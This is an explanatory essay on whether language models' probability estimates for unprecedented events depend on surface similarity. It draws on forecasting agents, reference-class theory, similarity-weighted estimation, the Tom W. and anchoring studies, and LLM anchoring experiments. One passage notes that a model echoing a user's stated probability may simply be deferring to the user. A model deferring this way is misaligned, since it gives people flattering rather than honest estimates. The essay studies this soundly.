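# Are language model probability estimates for unprecedented events driven by surface similarity?

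## What a language model's probability for an unprecedented event is

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them how likely events are. Some events, such as rain in London in March, have a long record. An unprecedented event has no past frequency for the model to repeat, so the model's estimate may depend on what would cause the event or on the event's surface similarity to familiar cases.

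Some Silicon Valley philanthropists recently started a project to end respiratory infections, which no public-health programme has managed. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch how likely the US rate of colds is to halve by 2040. Such systems usually wrap a general-purpose model in a program that steers it through a long research process. Within two minutes, this one had started three subagents (further instances of the model, each with its own task) and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it returned a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that fifty years of vaccine work have failed, and that the project's own roadmap puts products on the market five to seven or more years from now. It added that people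 may not bother with a regular nasal spray against a mild illness, and that even a real halving might be impossible to verify because the US does not routinely count colds.

A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, gave 5–10%, depending on how one reads the question. Nobody can score these forecasts before 2040. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but three forecasters can agree because they all understand the obstacles, or because they all compare the project to other ambitious medical projects that achieved little. The model's list of reasons does not settle which, since the model generates its reasons the same way it generates its number.

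### From prompt to number

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Raising a setting called temperature makes the model pick less likely tokens more often. When the temperature is near zero, it almost always picks the most likely token.

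The simplest way to get a forecast from a language model is to ask for one. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, told models to reply only with a number between 0 and 1, then asked for the probability of events such as Greece leaving the EU by 2025. Forecasting agents research the question first. The agent in *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a question and a date. It searches for news articles published on or before that date and opens some of them in full. It can also write and run code, for instance to calculate how often something has happened before. Each result is added to the text the model reads at its next step, until the model gives a probability for every possible outcome.

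Either procedure produces an elicited probability, which is the number a model outputs when someone asks how likely an event is. This is different from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Suppose that, when the answer about colds is due, the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the token "7" and 0.2 to the token "5". The model then has a 0.4 chance of writing "7", which would make its elicited probability for the halving of colds 7%. If it samples "5" instead, the elicited probability is 5%.

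Researchers sometimes estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities. For questions with a known answer, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares the model's stated probability of being right with the average probability of the tokens in its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the stated probability is a direct readout of token probabilities or a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Both papers deal with confidence in an answer that the model has already given and that someone can check. A forecast for 2040 is not that kind of answer, so their findings may not apply to it.

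### Events without an agreed frequency

Forecasters often start by grouping a new case with past cases, which are called the reference class. The base rate is the share of that class in which the event happened. If 100 cardinals are candidates at a conclave and one becomes Pope, the base rate for a cardinal is 1%.

Any event belongs to many classes, and its base rate depends on which one a forecaster chooses. A forecaster in 2006 estimating the probability of a US banking panic the following year could have used the years since 1934, when deposit insurance began. *Slapped in the Face by the Invisible Hand* (Gorton, 2009) notes that the country had seen no panics in that period, which gives a base rate of zero. The paper also quotes a writer of 1908 who named 1837, 1857, 1873 and 1893 as memorable panic years before the panic of 1907. Five panics in the 71 years from 1837 to 1907 give a base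 rate of about 7% a year. Both counts are correct, but forecasters who rely on them disagree about whether deposit insurance had changed how a banking system fails, and more counting will not resolve that disagreement.

An unprecedented event is one with no past instance close enough to give an agreed frequency. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) applies a similar criterion to a set of test questions: the event lies in 2027 or later, in a domain where comparable events are rare or absent. Its examples include the experimental confirmation of a fifth fundamental force by 2035 and the planetary-scale use of stratospheric aerosols against global warming before 2040. Another example, whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of all African trade by 2030, fits less well, because statisticians publish trade figures every year and a forecaster can extend the series. Lack of precedent is a matter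 of degree, so a forecaster can weight all past cases by their similarity to the new one. The estimate then depends heavily on what counts as similar.

### Comparing and scoring small probabilities

Unprecedented events often get small probabilities, which are hard to compare in percentage points because a one-point change matters much more at 1% than at 50%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), account for this difference. Going from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.7, while going from 50% to 51% raises them by 0.04. A forecast of 50% would have to rise to 67% to match the first change. Log-odds also make it simple to update a forecast on new evidence. By Bayes' rule, news that is twice as likely if the event is coming as if it is not adds 0.69 to the log-odds, whatever the initial forecast.

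Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a set of events a 10% probability, one in ten of them occurs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The 7% forecast for colds will score 0.0049 if the halving does not happen and 0.8649 if it does.

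A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming Pope. One of them is elected, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners is elected, a rate of 20% rather than 10%, so this forecast is poorly calibrated, but it is more useful. In this case the Brier score ranks the two forecasts correctly, at 0.0085 for the second and 0.0099 for the first (lower is better).

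The Brier score, though, barely reflects skill on rare events. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b can expect a score of b(1−b), which is 0.25 for coin-toss questions and only 0.0475 for events with a 5% base rate. Paleka and colleagues consider a set with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no skill on the coin tosses averages 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, gets a better (lower) average of about 0.1. Stating 4% for an event whose true chance is 2% worsens the expected score by 0.0004, although the estimate is double the true chance. A model can therefore do well on ForecastBench, a benchmark that includes questions still open when models answer them, and still be wrong by a factor of two or more on its rare events.

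### Surface and structural similarity

When counting doesn't settle the estimate, it has to rest partly on resemblance. Psychologists who study analogy distinguish surface similarity from structural similarity. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) calls a feature structural if it plays a causal role in reaching the goal, and surface if it does not. The paper discusses two problems. In one, a general captures a fortress by sending small units along many roads at once. In the other, a doctor destroys a tumour without harming the healthy tissue around it by aiming weak X-rays at it from many directions. Armies and X-rays have little in common, but both plans work because the target is in the middle and the forces can converge on it. If the doctor had only one X-ray source, that structural similarity would disappear, even though the story would read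 almost the same.

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, define the types of similarity by what two things share. In "heat is like water", the two share relations, whereas a glass tabletop that gleams like water shares only its appearance. They note that the types have no sharp boundaries between them. The causal test is more useful for forecasting if the event replaces the goal. Structural similarity is then resemblance in the causes, constraints and incentives that decide whether the event will happen. Surface similarity is resemblance in words, names, topic or setting that has no bearing on whether it will.

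The Montreal and Kyoto protocols are both international agreements about a global atmospheric risk, and both raise the same disputes between rich and poor countries and between generations. But Montreal largely ended the production of chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, while Kyoto led to only modest steps on greenhouse gases. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, traces much of the difference to what each agreement offered the United States. Complying with Montreal was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country complied, whereas complying with Kyoto was not worthwhile even if every other country did. A forecaster who judged Kyoto's prospects by Montreal's record would have relied on the similarities between the agreements and overlooked this difference in incentives.

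Bank runs are the opposite case. In the 19th century, depositors crowded into banks to demand cash. In August 2007, financial firms ran on the repo market, where a firm with perhaps $500 million in cash lends it for a night or so and holds bonds as collateral. Firms refused to renew these loans or demanded more collateral for the same cash. This looked little like a crowd outside a bank, but Gorton argues that the mechanism was the same. In his account, lenders had treated uninsured short-term debt as safe without looking into it, until a shock (falling house prices) gave them reason to doubt it and they all pulled back at once. If he is right, the panics before 1934 belonged in the reference class for 2007, and the quiet decades that followed were a misleading precedent because deposit insurance did not cover repo.

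### The hypothesis and three rival explanations

The hypothesis is that the probabilities elicited from a language model change with surface similarity even when an experimenter holds the relevant evidence fixed, and that they change more when there are fewer precedents.

Either part can turn out false. One test uses two versions of a question about an untried treaty. The parties, incentives and enforcement are identical, but the wording of one version recalls a famous success and that of the other a famous failure. If the answers to the two versions differ no more than repeated answers to a single version do, the first part is false. If they differ more than that, but a similar change in wording shifts the log-odds just as much for a question with hundreds of good precedents, the second part is false. Sensitivity to surface similarity would then be a general problem with asking models for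 probabilities, not one specific to unprecedented events. Rounding complicates the comparison. A model that writes only whole percentages cannot raise an estimate of 1% by less than 0.7 in log-odds, so rounding alone can make estimates for rare events look unstable.

Holyoak and Koh offer a reason to expect the second part, at least in people. People understand unfamiliar problems poorly, so they cannot reliably tell which features matter, and irrelevant features influence which earlier case they recall. Whether language models share this weakness is an empirical question, and a shifted estimate can have at least three other explanations.

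Random variation between runs is the most obvious of them. A coherent judge who learns nothing new should give the same probability twice, but, as Zhu and Griffiths note, language models can answer an identical prompt differently each time. Agents that search also vary because they may read different articles on each run. The forecasting system in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) includes a supervisor agent to reconcile disparate forecasts of the same event. A single answer to each version of a question therefore can't show that the change between versions affected the estimate.

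A model may also lack a relevant fact. Its training data ends at a cutoff date, and if it has not seen the decisive news, it may fall back on cases that look similar. Ye and colleagues separate this problem from poor judgement. For example, everything published by a given date might support a forecast of 20%, while the articles the agent read support 10% and the agent reports 4%. The step from 20% to 10% is an information gap, and the step from 10% to 4% is a reporting gap. Surface similarity could contribute to the information gap by steering the agent's search towards lookalike cases, or to the reporting gap by leading the agent to give those cases too much weight. If missing knowledge is the whole explanation, the effect of surface similarity should disappear when the experimenter adds the missing facts to the prompt.

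The model may instead be making reasonable use of the only evidence in the prompt, and this remaining rival explanation is the hardest to exclude. Schwarz (2004), in *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation*, objects that psychological experiments routinely present irrelevant information in a way that implies its relevance, and so overstate how often people err. The same objection applies to a prompt that asks about a fifth force and includes an article on a puzzling measurement, because people usually have a reason for pasting in an article. *Base rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation* describes varying this presumption of relevance with human subjects by presenting information either as a psychologist's statement or as a random sample drawn by a computer. An experimenter can likewise tell a model that a passage was picked at random.

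Reasonable updating alone could produce the pattern that the second part of the hypothesis predicts. Suppose an event has happened in 1 of 10 comparable cases, and the prompt reports one more case in which it happened. The base rate rises from 10% to 18%. If the event had happened in 10 of 100 cases, the same report would raise the rate only to 11%. A forecaster with few precedents should therefore change an estimate more in response to a relevant case, so a large change is evidence of surface similarity only when the added material gives no reason to change the estimate.

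## Estimating a new event from similar past cases

Every forecaster relies on similarity to some extent, because counting past cases requires deciding which cases to count. Two correct counts of US banking panics gave 0% and 7% a year because they included different cases. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and many see it as a fatal objection to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival views have their own versions of the problem, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. A forecaster who calls 7% a personal opinion still needs some reason to believe it rather than 0%.

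Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, compare four events: a coin landing heads, the theft of a parked car, the success of an operation and a war in the Middle East within a year. No two coin tosses are exactly alike. People treat them as repetitions of one experiment because the differences seem not to matter, which is itself a judgement of similarity. With the operation, the differences do matter. Past patients differed in age, weight and blood pressure, and had different surgeons. If a physician counts only patients who match the new one in every respect, there may be none. Counting everyone gives a large sample, but many of the cases have little bearing on this patient. For the war, it isn't even clear what counts as a case, such as whether a two-year war counts once or twice, or whether wars of biblical times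 count at all.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can minimise the reference class problem across many individual predictions but cannot solve it for any single one. Questions about unprecedented events usually concern a single case, so this limit applies to them.

### The similarity-weighted estimate

Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, analyse a rule for weighting past cases by their similarity to the new one. For an event that either happens or does not, the estimate is

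p = Σ s(i) y(i) / Σ s(i)

Here y(i) is 1 if the event happened in past case i and 0 if it did not, and s(i) is a positive weight that increases with the similarity between case i and the new one. The estimate is the total weight of the cases in which the event happened, divided by the total weight of all cases. If all weights are equal, the estimate is the base rate of the whole set. If identical cases get a weight of 1 and all others 0, the estimate is the base rate of the narrowest possible class. Most weightings fall between these extremes. A forecaster has reason to include less similar cases only when identical ones are scarce.

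The main argument for the rule is an axiom about combining evidence. Suppose a patient consults two doctors who reason alike but have seen different patients, and each concludes that an operation is more likely to succeed than to fail. The axiom requires them to reach the same conclusion after pooling their records. This excludes any insight that emerges only from the pooled data, such as a trend. Gilboa and colleagues give an example in which an event happened in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of cases when some variable was 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. Most people would guess 50% for a value of 5, but a weighted average of past outcomes can never exceed 40%.

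This limitation is serious for unprecedented events. If y(i) records whether the exact event happened, it is 0 in every past case, so the estimate is 0 whatever the weights. To get any other answer, the forecaster must describe the event more broadly, such as "a treaty meets its target" rather than "countries stop making this gas". Choosing how broadly to describe it is another judgement of similarity.

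The rule also assumes that past cases do not affect the new one. This is roughly true of patients but not of wars, because governments learn from the last war and may start the next one over disputes it left unsettled. Gilboa and colleagues do not think their rule gives an objective probability of war, and they know of no other method that does.

### A worked example

Suppose governments sign a treaty to limit a manufactured gas that warms the atmosphere. Cutting the gas is expensive, and each country would rather leave the cuts to the others. A forecaster wants to use five earlier treaties to estimate the probability that this one will meet its target. The treaties and the weights in the table are invented. Each earlier treaty's structural weight depends on how closely its countries' incentives match those in the new case, and its surface weight depends on how similar its subject sounds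 to the new treaty's.

| Past treaty | Incentives | Met its target | Structural weight | Surface weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a refrigerant gas | Each country gained by complying, whatever the others did | Yes | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Ban on a spray-can gas | Each country gained by complying, whatever the others did | Yes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cap on smoke from power stations | Each country gained by leaving the cuts to others | No | 0.9 | 0.7 |
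| Quotas for an ocean fishery | Each country gained by overfishing | No | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Limits on pumping from a shared aquifer | Each country gained by overpumping, but there were only two and they could watch each other | No | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With structural weights, the two successes have a combined weight of 0.4 out of 2.5, so the estimate is 16%. With surface weights, they have 1.7 out of 2.6, so the estimate is 65%. Equal weights would give 40%. The odds of success are ten times as high with surface weights as with structural weights, a difference of 2.3 in log-odds, although both estimates use the same record of past treaties.

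Now suppose that fifty earlier treaties also match the new one in both incentives and subject, so that each gets a weight of 1 under either scheme, and that ten of them met their targets. The structural estimate becomes 20% and the surface estimate 22%, a difference of only 0.15 in log-odds. A forecaster who always weights cases by surface features will therefore make large errors only when close precedents are scarce. If language models weighted cases this way, their estimates would show the pattern in the second part of the hypothesis, even if they handled new and familiar events in the same way.

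Gilboa and colleagues suggest that the forecaster choose the similarity weights that would have predicted past outcomes best. In a large set of medical records, these might give a patient's age a large weight and the choice of hospital almost none. But Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) show that there is usually a single best similarity function only when there are many observations and few relevant variables. With many variables and few observations, several functions typically fit equally well, so reasonable people with the same records can hold different beliefs.

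Among the five treaties, incentives separate the successes from the failures perfectly, but so does the subject, because both successes concerned a manufactured gas and none of the failures did. The new treaty resembles the failures in its incentives and the successes in its subject. Five outcomes are too few to show which feature matters, so the forecaster needs to know something about why governments comply with treaties.

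### Judging likelihood by resemblance

People sometimes disregard a usable base rate and judge by resemblance instead. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) asked three groups about nine fields of graduate study. The first group, of 69 people, estimated what share of first-year graduate students in the US was enrolled in each field. The second, of 65, read a personality sketch of a student, Tom W., and ranked the fields by how similar he was to a typical student in each. The sketch described an intelligent but uncreative man who liked order, made corny puns and had little sympathy for other people. The third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, read the same sketch and ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They also learned that a psychologist had written the sketch during Tom's last year of high school, using projective tests, which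 infer personality from responses to ambiguous material.

The likelihood rankings correlated at 0.97 with the similarity rankings and at −0.65 with the estimated base rates. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education. But the group asked about base rates had estimated that 7% of students were in computer science and 20% in humanities and education.

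Kahneman and Tversky called this way of judging representativeness: people rate an outcome as likely to the extent that it looks typical of the evidence. (Psychologists have also used it to explain conjunction errors, in which people give "A and B" a higher probability than B alone.)

Similarity can be good evidence. By Bayes' rule, if computer science students were more than about three times as likely as humanities and education students to fit the sketch, a student's fit with the sketch would outweigh the difference in base rates. Kahneman and Tversky accept that representative outcomes are often more likely, but they argue that people rely on similarity just as much when the description is unreliable. The psychology students' median estimate was that predictions from projective tests would pick the right field only 23% of the time, yet they ranked the fields almost exactly by similarity.

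A follow-up experiment tested this more directly. Participants read five short sketches of schoolboys and ranked the same nine fields for each boy. The experimenters told one group that such predictions were right in about 55% of cases and another that they were right in about 27%. The second group should have relied more on base rates. Its members were less confident, giving their top choices an average probability of 56%, compared with 70% in the first group. But their rankings followed the base rates about as weakly, with an average correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.13 in the first group. The validity of similarity as evidence can't explain this result, because people should give evidence less weight when it is less reliable.

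In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky included the base rate in the question. They told 85 people that the descriptions they would read were drawn at random from a set describing 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that the set described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. For any description, the odds that it belonged to an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the second group, so a description rated 50% in the first group should have been rated 84% in the second. The average answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

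When participants were asked about a man they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30% or 70%, depending on their group. They then read about "Dick", a married man of 30 with high ability and no children, whose description fitted an engineer no better than a lawyer. The median answer was 50% in both groups, so a description with no relevant information led people to disregard a base rate they had just used correctly. Schwarz's objection is somewhat persuasive here, since participants could assume that an experimenter who supplies a description means them to use it. It is less persuasive for the follow-up experiment, in which participants were told how unreliable the descriptions were.

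All these studies had a base rate to compare the answers with, which either the participants estimated or the experimenters stated. An unprecedented event has no agreed base rate, so even a correlation of 0.97 between judged similarity and judged likelihood would not by itself prove an error. The more informative tests change something that should affect the answer, such as the reliability of the evidence, and check whether the answer changes.

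### How people estimated the risk of Covid

In 2020, nobody had long experience of Covid. Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025), in *Imagining the Future*, surveyed 4,525 Americans in May, July and November–December 2020, before vaccines became available. For each of several age, race and gender groups, respondents estimated how many of 1,000 people who caught Covid in the next nine weeks would die. They also reported whether they or a family member had been in hospital during the past year for a reason other than Covid. At the start of the survey, they had estimated how many Americans in 1,000 have red hair.

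The average estimate of the fatality rate was 8.6% and the median was 3.3%, while scientists at the time put it at about 0.68%. Respondents also disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 1.2% to 11%. Several differences between them had little to do with Covid:

- Respondents who had been in hospital for another reason gave an average of 11.8%, compared with 7.9% among the rest.
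- The third of respondents with the highest estimates for red hair gave 12.2% for Covid deaths, and the third with the lowest gave 7.0%.
- When asked about their own risk, people aged 18–30 gave an average of 8%, and those over about 70 gave 3.6%. The true figures were about 0.01% and 4.7%, so the young overestimated their risk enormously and the old somewhat underestimated theirs.

To explain these differences, Bordalo and colleagues propose a model of memory in which someone thinking about a new risk recalls either a statistic from the media or personal experiences. Experiences that are frequent or similar to the risk are more likely to come to mind, and they interfere with recall of others. The person then uses what they recall to imagine the event. The more a recalled experience resembles the event, the easier the event is to imagine, and the higher the estimate.

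An experience can therefore raise or lower an estimate. A hospital stay makes it easier to imagine dying of a new disease. A divorce or a lost job barely helps people imagine that, but it can keep more relevant memories from coming to mind, which lowers the estimate. According to the model, this is why older people were less pessimistic, since they remembered surviving many hardships, most of them unlike Covid.

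This differs from a weighted average of outcomes. Respondents who had been in hospital had survived, so for the event "died of an illness", each of their stays is a similar case with y(i) = 0, and adding it to the formula should lower the estimate. These respondents instead gave higher estimates. They may have seen other patients die, but a simpler explanation, based on the model, is that being in hospital helped them picture the event even though they had survived.

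The survey alone cannot establish this. People who go to hospital differ from people who do not, and some may have been admitted for respiratory diseases that were informative about Covid. Bordalo and colleagues reply that the hospital group's estimate was even further from the truth. They take the result for red hair as a sign that some people find rare things easier to imagine. It could also mean that some people write large numbers whenever a question asks for a small share of 1,000, in which case memory would explain little of the result.

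Their experiment on the risk of a severe cyberattack avoids some of these problems because the researchers chose particular experiences and prompted some participants to recall them before giving an estimate. Recalling an experience raised estimates more if the experience was more similar to a cyberattack, even when it came from another area of life. Recalling it also weakened the influence of participants' other experiences. In a later study of people in the Netherlands, *The Psychology of Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues), recalling personal financial or health troubles also changed expectations about inflation and house prices.

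### What carries over to language models

Findings about people are weak evidence about language models. Models have no personal memories of events such as hospital stays, and their training text contains far more statistics than any survey respondent has read. They may have learned human habits of judgement from that text, but it also includes explanations of Bayes' rule and many discussions of the Tom W. problem.

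The experimental designs transfer better to language models. A researcher can ask a model for similarity rankings, base rates and predictions in separate conversations, then check whether the predictions follow similarity or base rates. The researcher can just as easily keep a description fixed and change the base rate in the prompt. The Covid study suggests another test, in which the prompt describes a similar case where the event did not happen. A model that averages outcomes should then lower its estimate, whereas a model that responds to how vividly the prompt depicts the event might raise it.

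Language models also have a more direct link to similarity weighting. Most are transformers, neural networks that use an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of the text. To predict the next token, an attention step scores how well the current position matches each earlier one. It takes the exponentials of the scores to get positive weights, then uses them to average the information stored at the earlier positions. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that statisticians have known this calculation since 1964 as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. It has the same form as the similarity-weighted estimate, with the exponential of the matching score as s(i). Statisticians call a similarity function used this way a kernel, and the method kernel regression.

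That describes a single step. A transformer performs many, with other calculations in between, so the whole model may not behave like a weighted average. Researchers have studied whether it does mainly through in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under simplifying assumptions about how text arises, ideal Bayesian predictions from such a prompt approach a similarity-weighted average of the examples' answers as the number of examples grows.

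Han and colleagues also examined GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The prompts contained short texts labelled as positive or negative, followed by a new text for the model to label. They averaged the example labels using the attention weights from individual attention heads (units that each perform their own attention step). For some heads in layers 16 to 21, the resulting label matched the model's answer in up to 89.2% of cases.

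GPT-J labelled 89.6% of the texts correctly, and the best reconstruction labelled 86.4% correctly. Because the task has only two possible answers, two methods with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree about 79% of the time. The researchers also compared many heads and reported the best, which tends to raise the match. The match is still higher than 79%, so it is some evidence that the model was doing something like weighted averaging on this task.

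*Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) proves that a transformer can carry out kernel regression exactly, and reports attention scores that closely track a standard kernel in which weight falls with distance. The proof shows that this is possible, but training may lead a transformer to do something else. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review of this research, describes competing accounts in which transformers carry out gradient descent, ridge regression or full Bayesian inference on the examples. These accounts can imply different forecasts. For example, ridge regression fits a line to the data while penalising steep slopes, so it can continue a trend of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% to a value above 40%, which a weighted average cannot do.

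Han and colleagues also name two findings that their account does not explain. Changing the order of the examples can change a model's answer, although order makes no difference to a weighted average. Models can also still do well when the example labels are random, even though an average of those labels should be useless.

These experiments are very different from asking a model about colds in 2040. The typical forecasting prompt contains no solved examples, so the theorem about large numbers of examples is of little use here. The relevant past cases are mostly in the model's training data, which shaped its parameters but is not in the prompt. A model that reasons before it answers may write down past cases itself, and attention can then draw on them, but which cases it writes down depends on its training.

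Even if models did average over similar cases, their estimates need not depend on surface similarity. Attention compares internal representations that earlier layers compute from the text, and these can encode a treaty's incentives as well as its vocabulary. In the worked example, the same formula gave 16% or 65% depending on the weights. The mathematics of attention does not determine whether a model would place the new treaty closer to the refrigerant ban or to the fishery.

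## How irrelevant numbers move an estimate

A random number is the simplest way to test whether surface features move an estimate, because it is clearly irrelevant. If a number from a roulette wheel changes the estimate, the change is unjustified. When a new treaty sounds like an old one, it can be hard to tell whether the resemblance is relevant.

### The anchoring procedure

In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Psychologists call such a number an anchor because it may pull the estimate towards it.

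The anchoring index measures how strongly the anchors affect the answers. It is the difference between the answers under the high and low anchors, divided by the difference between the anchors. In this experiment it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. The index is negative if the answers move in the opposite direction from the anchors.

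The index is unreliable when the anchors are close together. Suppose the anchors are 100 and 110, and a model's answers vary randomly between 100 and 110 whichever anchor it sees. The anchors have no effect, but a single pair of answers can give any index from −1 to 1. A large index is therefore weak evidence of anchoring unless it comes from many questions or many repeats of each.

### Early studies of language models

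In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) put 62 questions from a prediction game to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, about quantities such as Tesla's share price the following Tuesday or Sunday's temperature in Ottawa. Each prompt included a background fact and either a low or a high hint, and the models answered each version 30 times. Answers were higher with the high hint than with the low one in all but 11 of 162 comparisons. Telling the models to ignore the hints, or to reason step by step, did not remove the effect.

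But many of the hints were relevant. The Tesla hints were the lowest and highest prices from the previous Tuesday. The Ottawa hints were other players' forecasts of 60°F and 76°F, and a forecast of 76°F is some reason to expect a warmer day. The study therefore shows that models used the hints, but it doesn't show that using them was a mistake.

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested clearly irrelevant anchors by writing out the roulette-wheel procedure as prompts for six open models with at most 7 billion parameters. The study calculated the probability that each model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, instead of sampling one answer. High anchors mostly raised the average of this distribution, but the size of the increase varied greatly between models.

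Results for larger models were mixed too. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5 in a pricing task, while three other models gave the same price in every run under both anchors. When a model never varies its answer, 20 runs of one question provide little more information than one run.

A number can also move an answer because the prompt presents it as true. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. One prompt overstated the number of errors in the passage by two, and another understated it by two. The stated counts therefore differed by four, and the counts that four GPT and Claude models reported differed by 82–94% of that amount. The counts from two Gemini models barely changed, though they were too low with every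 prompt. In one case, GPT-4o was told to expect six errors in a passage that had four, and it listed one real error and five unsupported ones.

Yang notes that this design does not separate anchoring from copying the number or following instructions. The same problem arises when a user gives an event a 30% chance and asks whether the model agrees. If the model answers 30%, it may be deferring to the user, which is a different failure from being influenced by an irrelevant number.

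### The same number from a random and a "reliable" source

Schwarz objected that participants in psychological experiments reasonably assume that whatever the experimenter mentions is relevant. A study can meet this objection by stating where the number came from, as Jhang (2026) did in an experiment on current models in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. In October 2026, before collecting the main data, Jhang published a plan that fixed the hypotheses and set 0.10 as the smallest anchoring index of practical interest.

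The main experiment used 50 factual questions with numerical answers. The high anchor was the true value times 1.5, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. If the true value was 600, the anchors were 900 and 400. One pair of prompts described the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. Another pair attributed the same two numbers to a reliable reference source. A further prompt contained no anchor. Each prompt went to the model in a new conversation, without web search or other tools.

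Because the anchors differ from the truth by equal ratios, Jhang calculates the index from natural logarithms. If a model's estimate is 660 with an anchor of 900 and 550 with an anchor of 400, its index is ln(660/550) / ln(900/400), or 0.22.

| Model | Index for random numbers (95% interval) | Index for "reliable" numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 |
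| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning setting | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning setting | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.04 (−0.94 to 0.98) | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.23 to 2.23) | −0.37 |

(The last column adds the difference that Jhang reports between the two kinds of source to the index for random numbers.)

Random numbers had almost no effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the same numbers moved their answers almost halfway toward them when the prompt attributed them to a "reliable" source. Since the models moved in that case, they were apparently unsure of some answers, yet they still disregarded the random numbers. This is the best evidence so far that strong models can distinguish relevant numbers from irrelevant ones, at least when the prompt makes the difference explicit.

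The result applies mainly to facts that the models knew. Jhang first asked each model ten other questions without anchors to check how often it already had the right answer. GPT-6.1 Sol, at 80%, and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash did too well on this check, so Jhang left their anchoring tests out of the formal analysis and only describes their results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 70%, which was low enough to stay in. Its formal test found no significant effect of random numbers, and its interval makes an index much above 0.10 unlikely for questions of this kind.

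The formal test also did not detect anchoring in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, but this result is almost uninformative because the interval, from −0.94 to 0.98, includes both no anchoring and nearly complete anchoring. For the interval to be this wide, the model's answers to some questions must have differed by large factors between the two anchors, in both directions.

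The interval around the high figure of 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, also includes zero. The model's index for "reliable" numbers is negative, which makes little sense if its estimates move toward any number it is given. Random variation, magnified by anchors that are fairly close together, could explain both figures. Jhang set no formal tests for this model, and the data do not establish that it anchors strongly.

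### Asking for five estimates instead of one

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making several guesses and averaging them. Jhang tested a version of this with language models by asking for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely the model thought it was. One question described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with most of the weight on 1% and 2%, for a weighted average of 1.925%.

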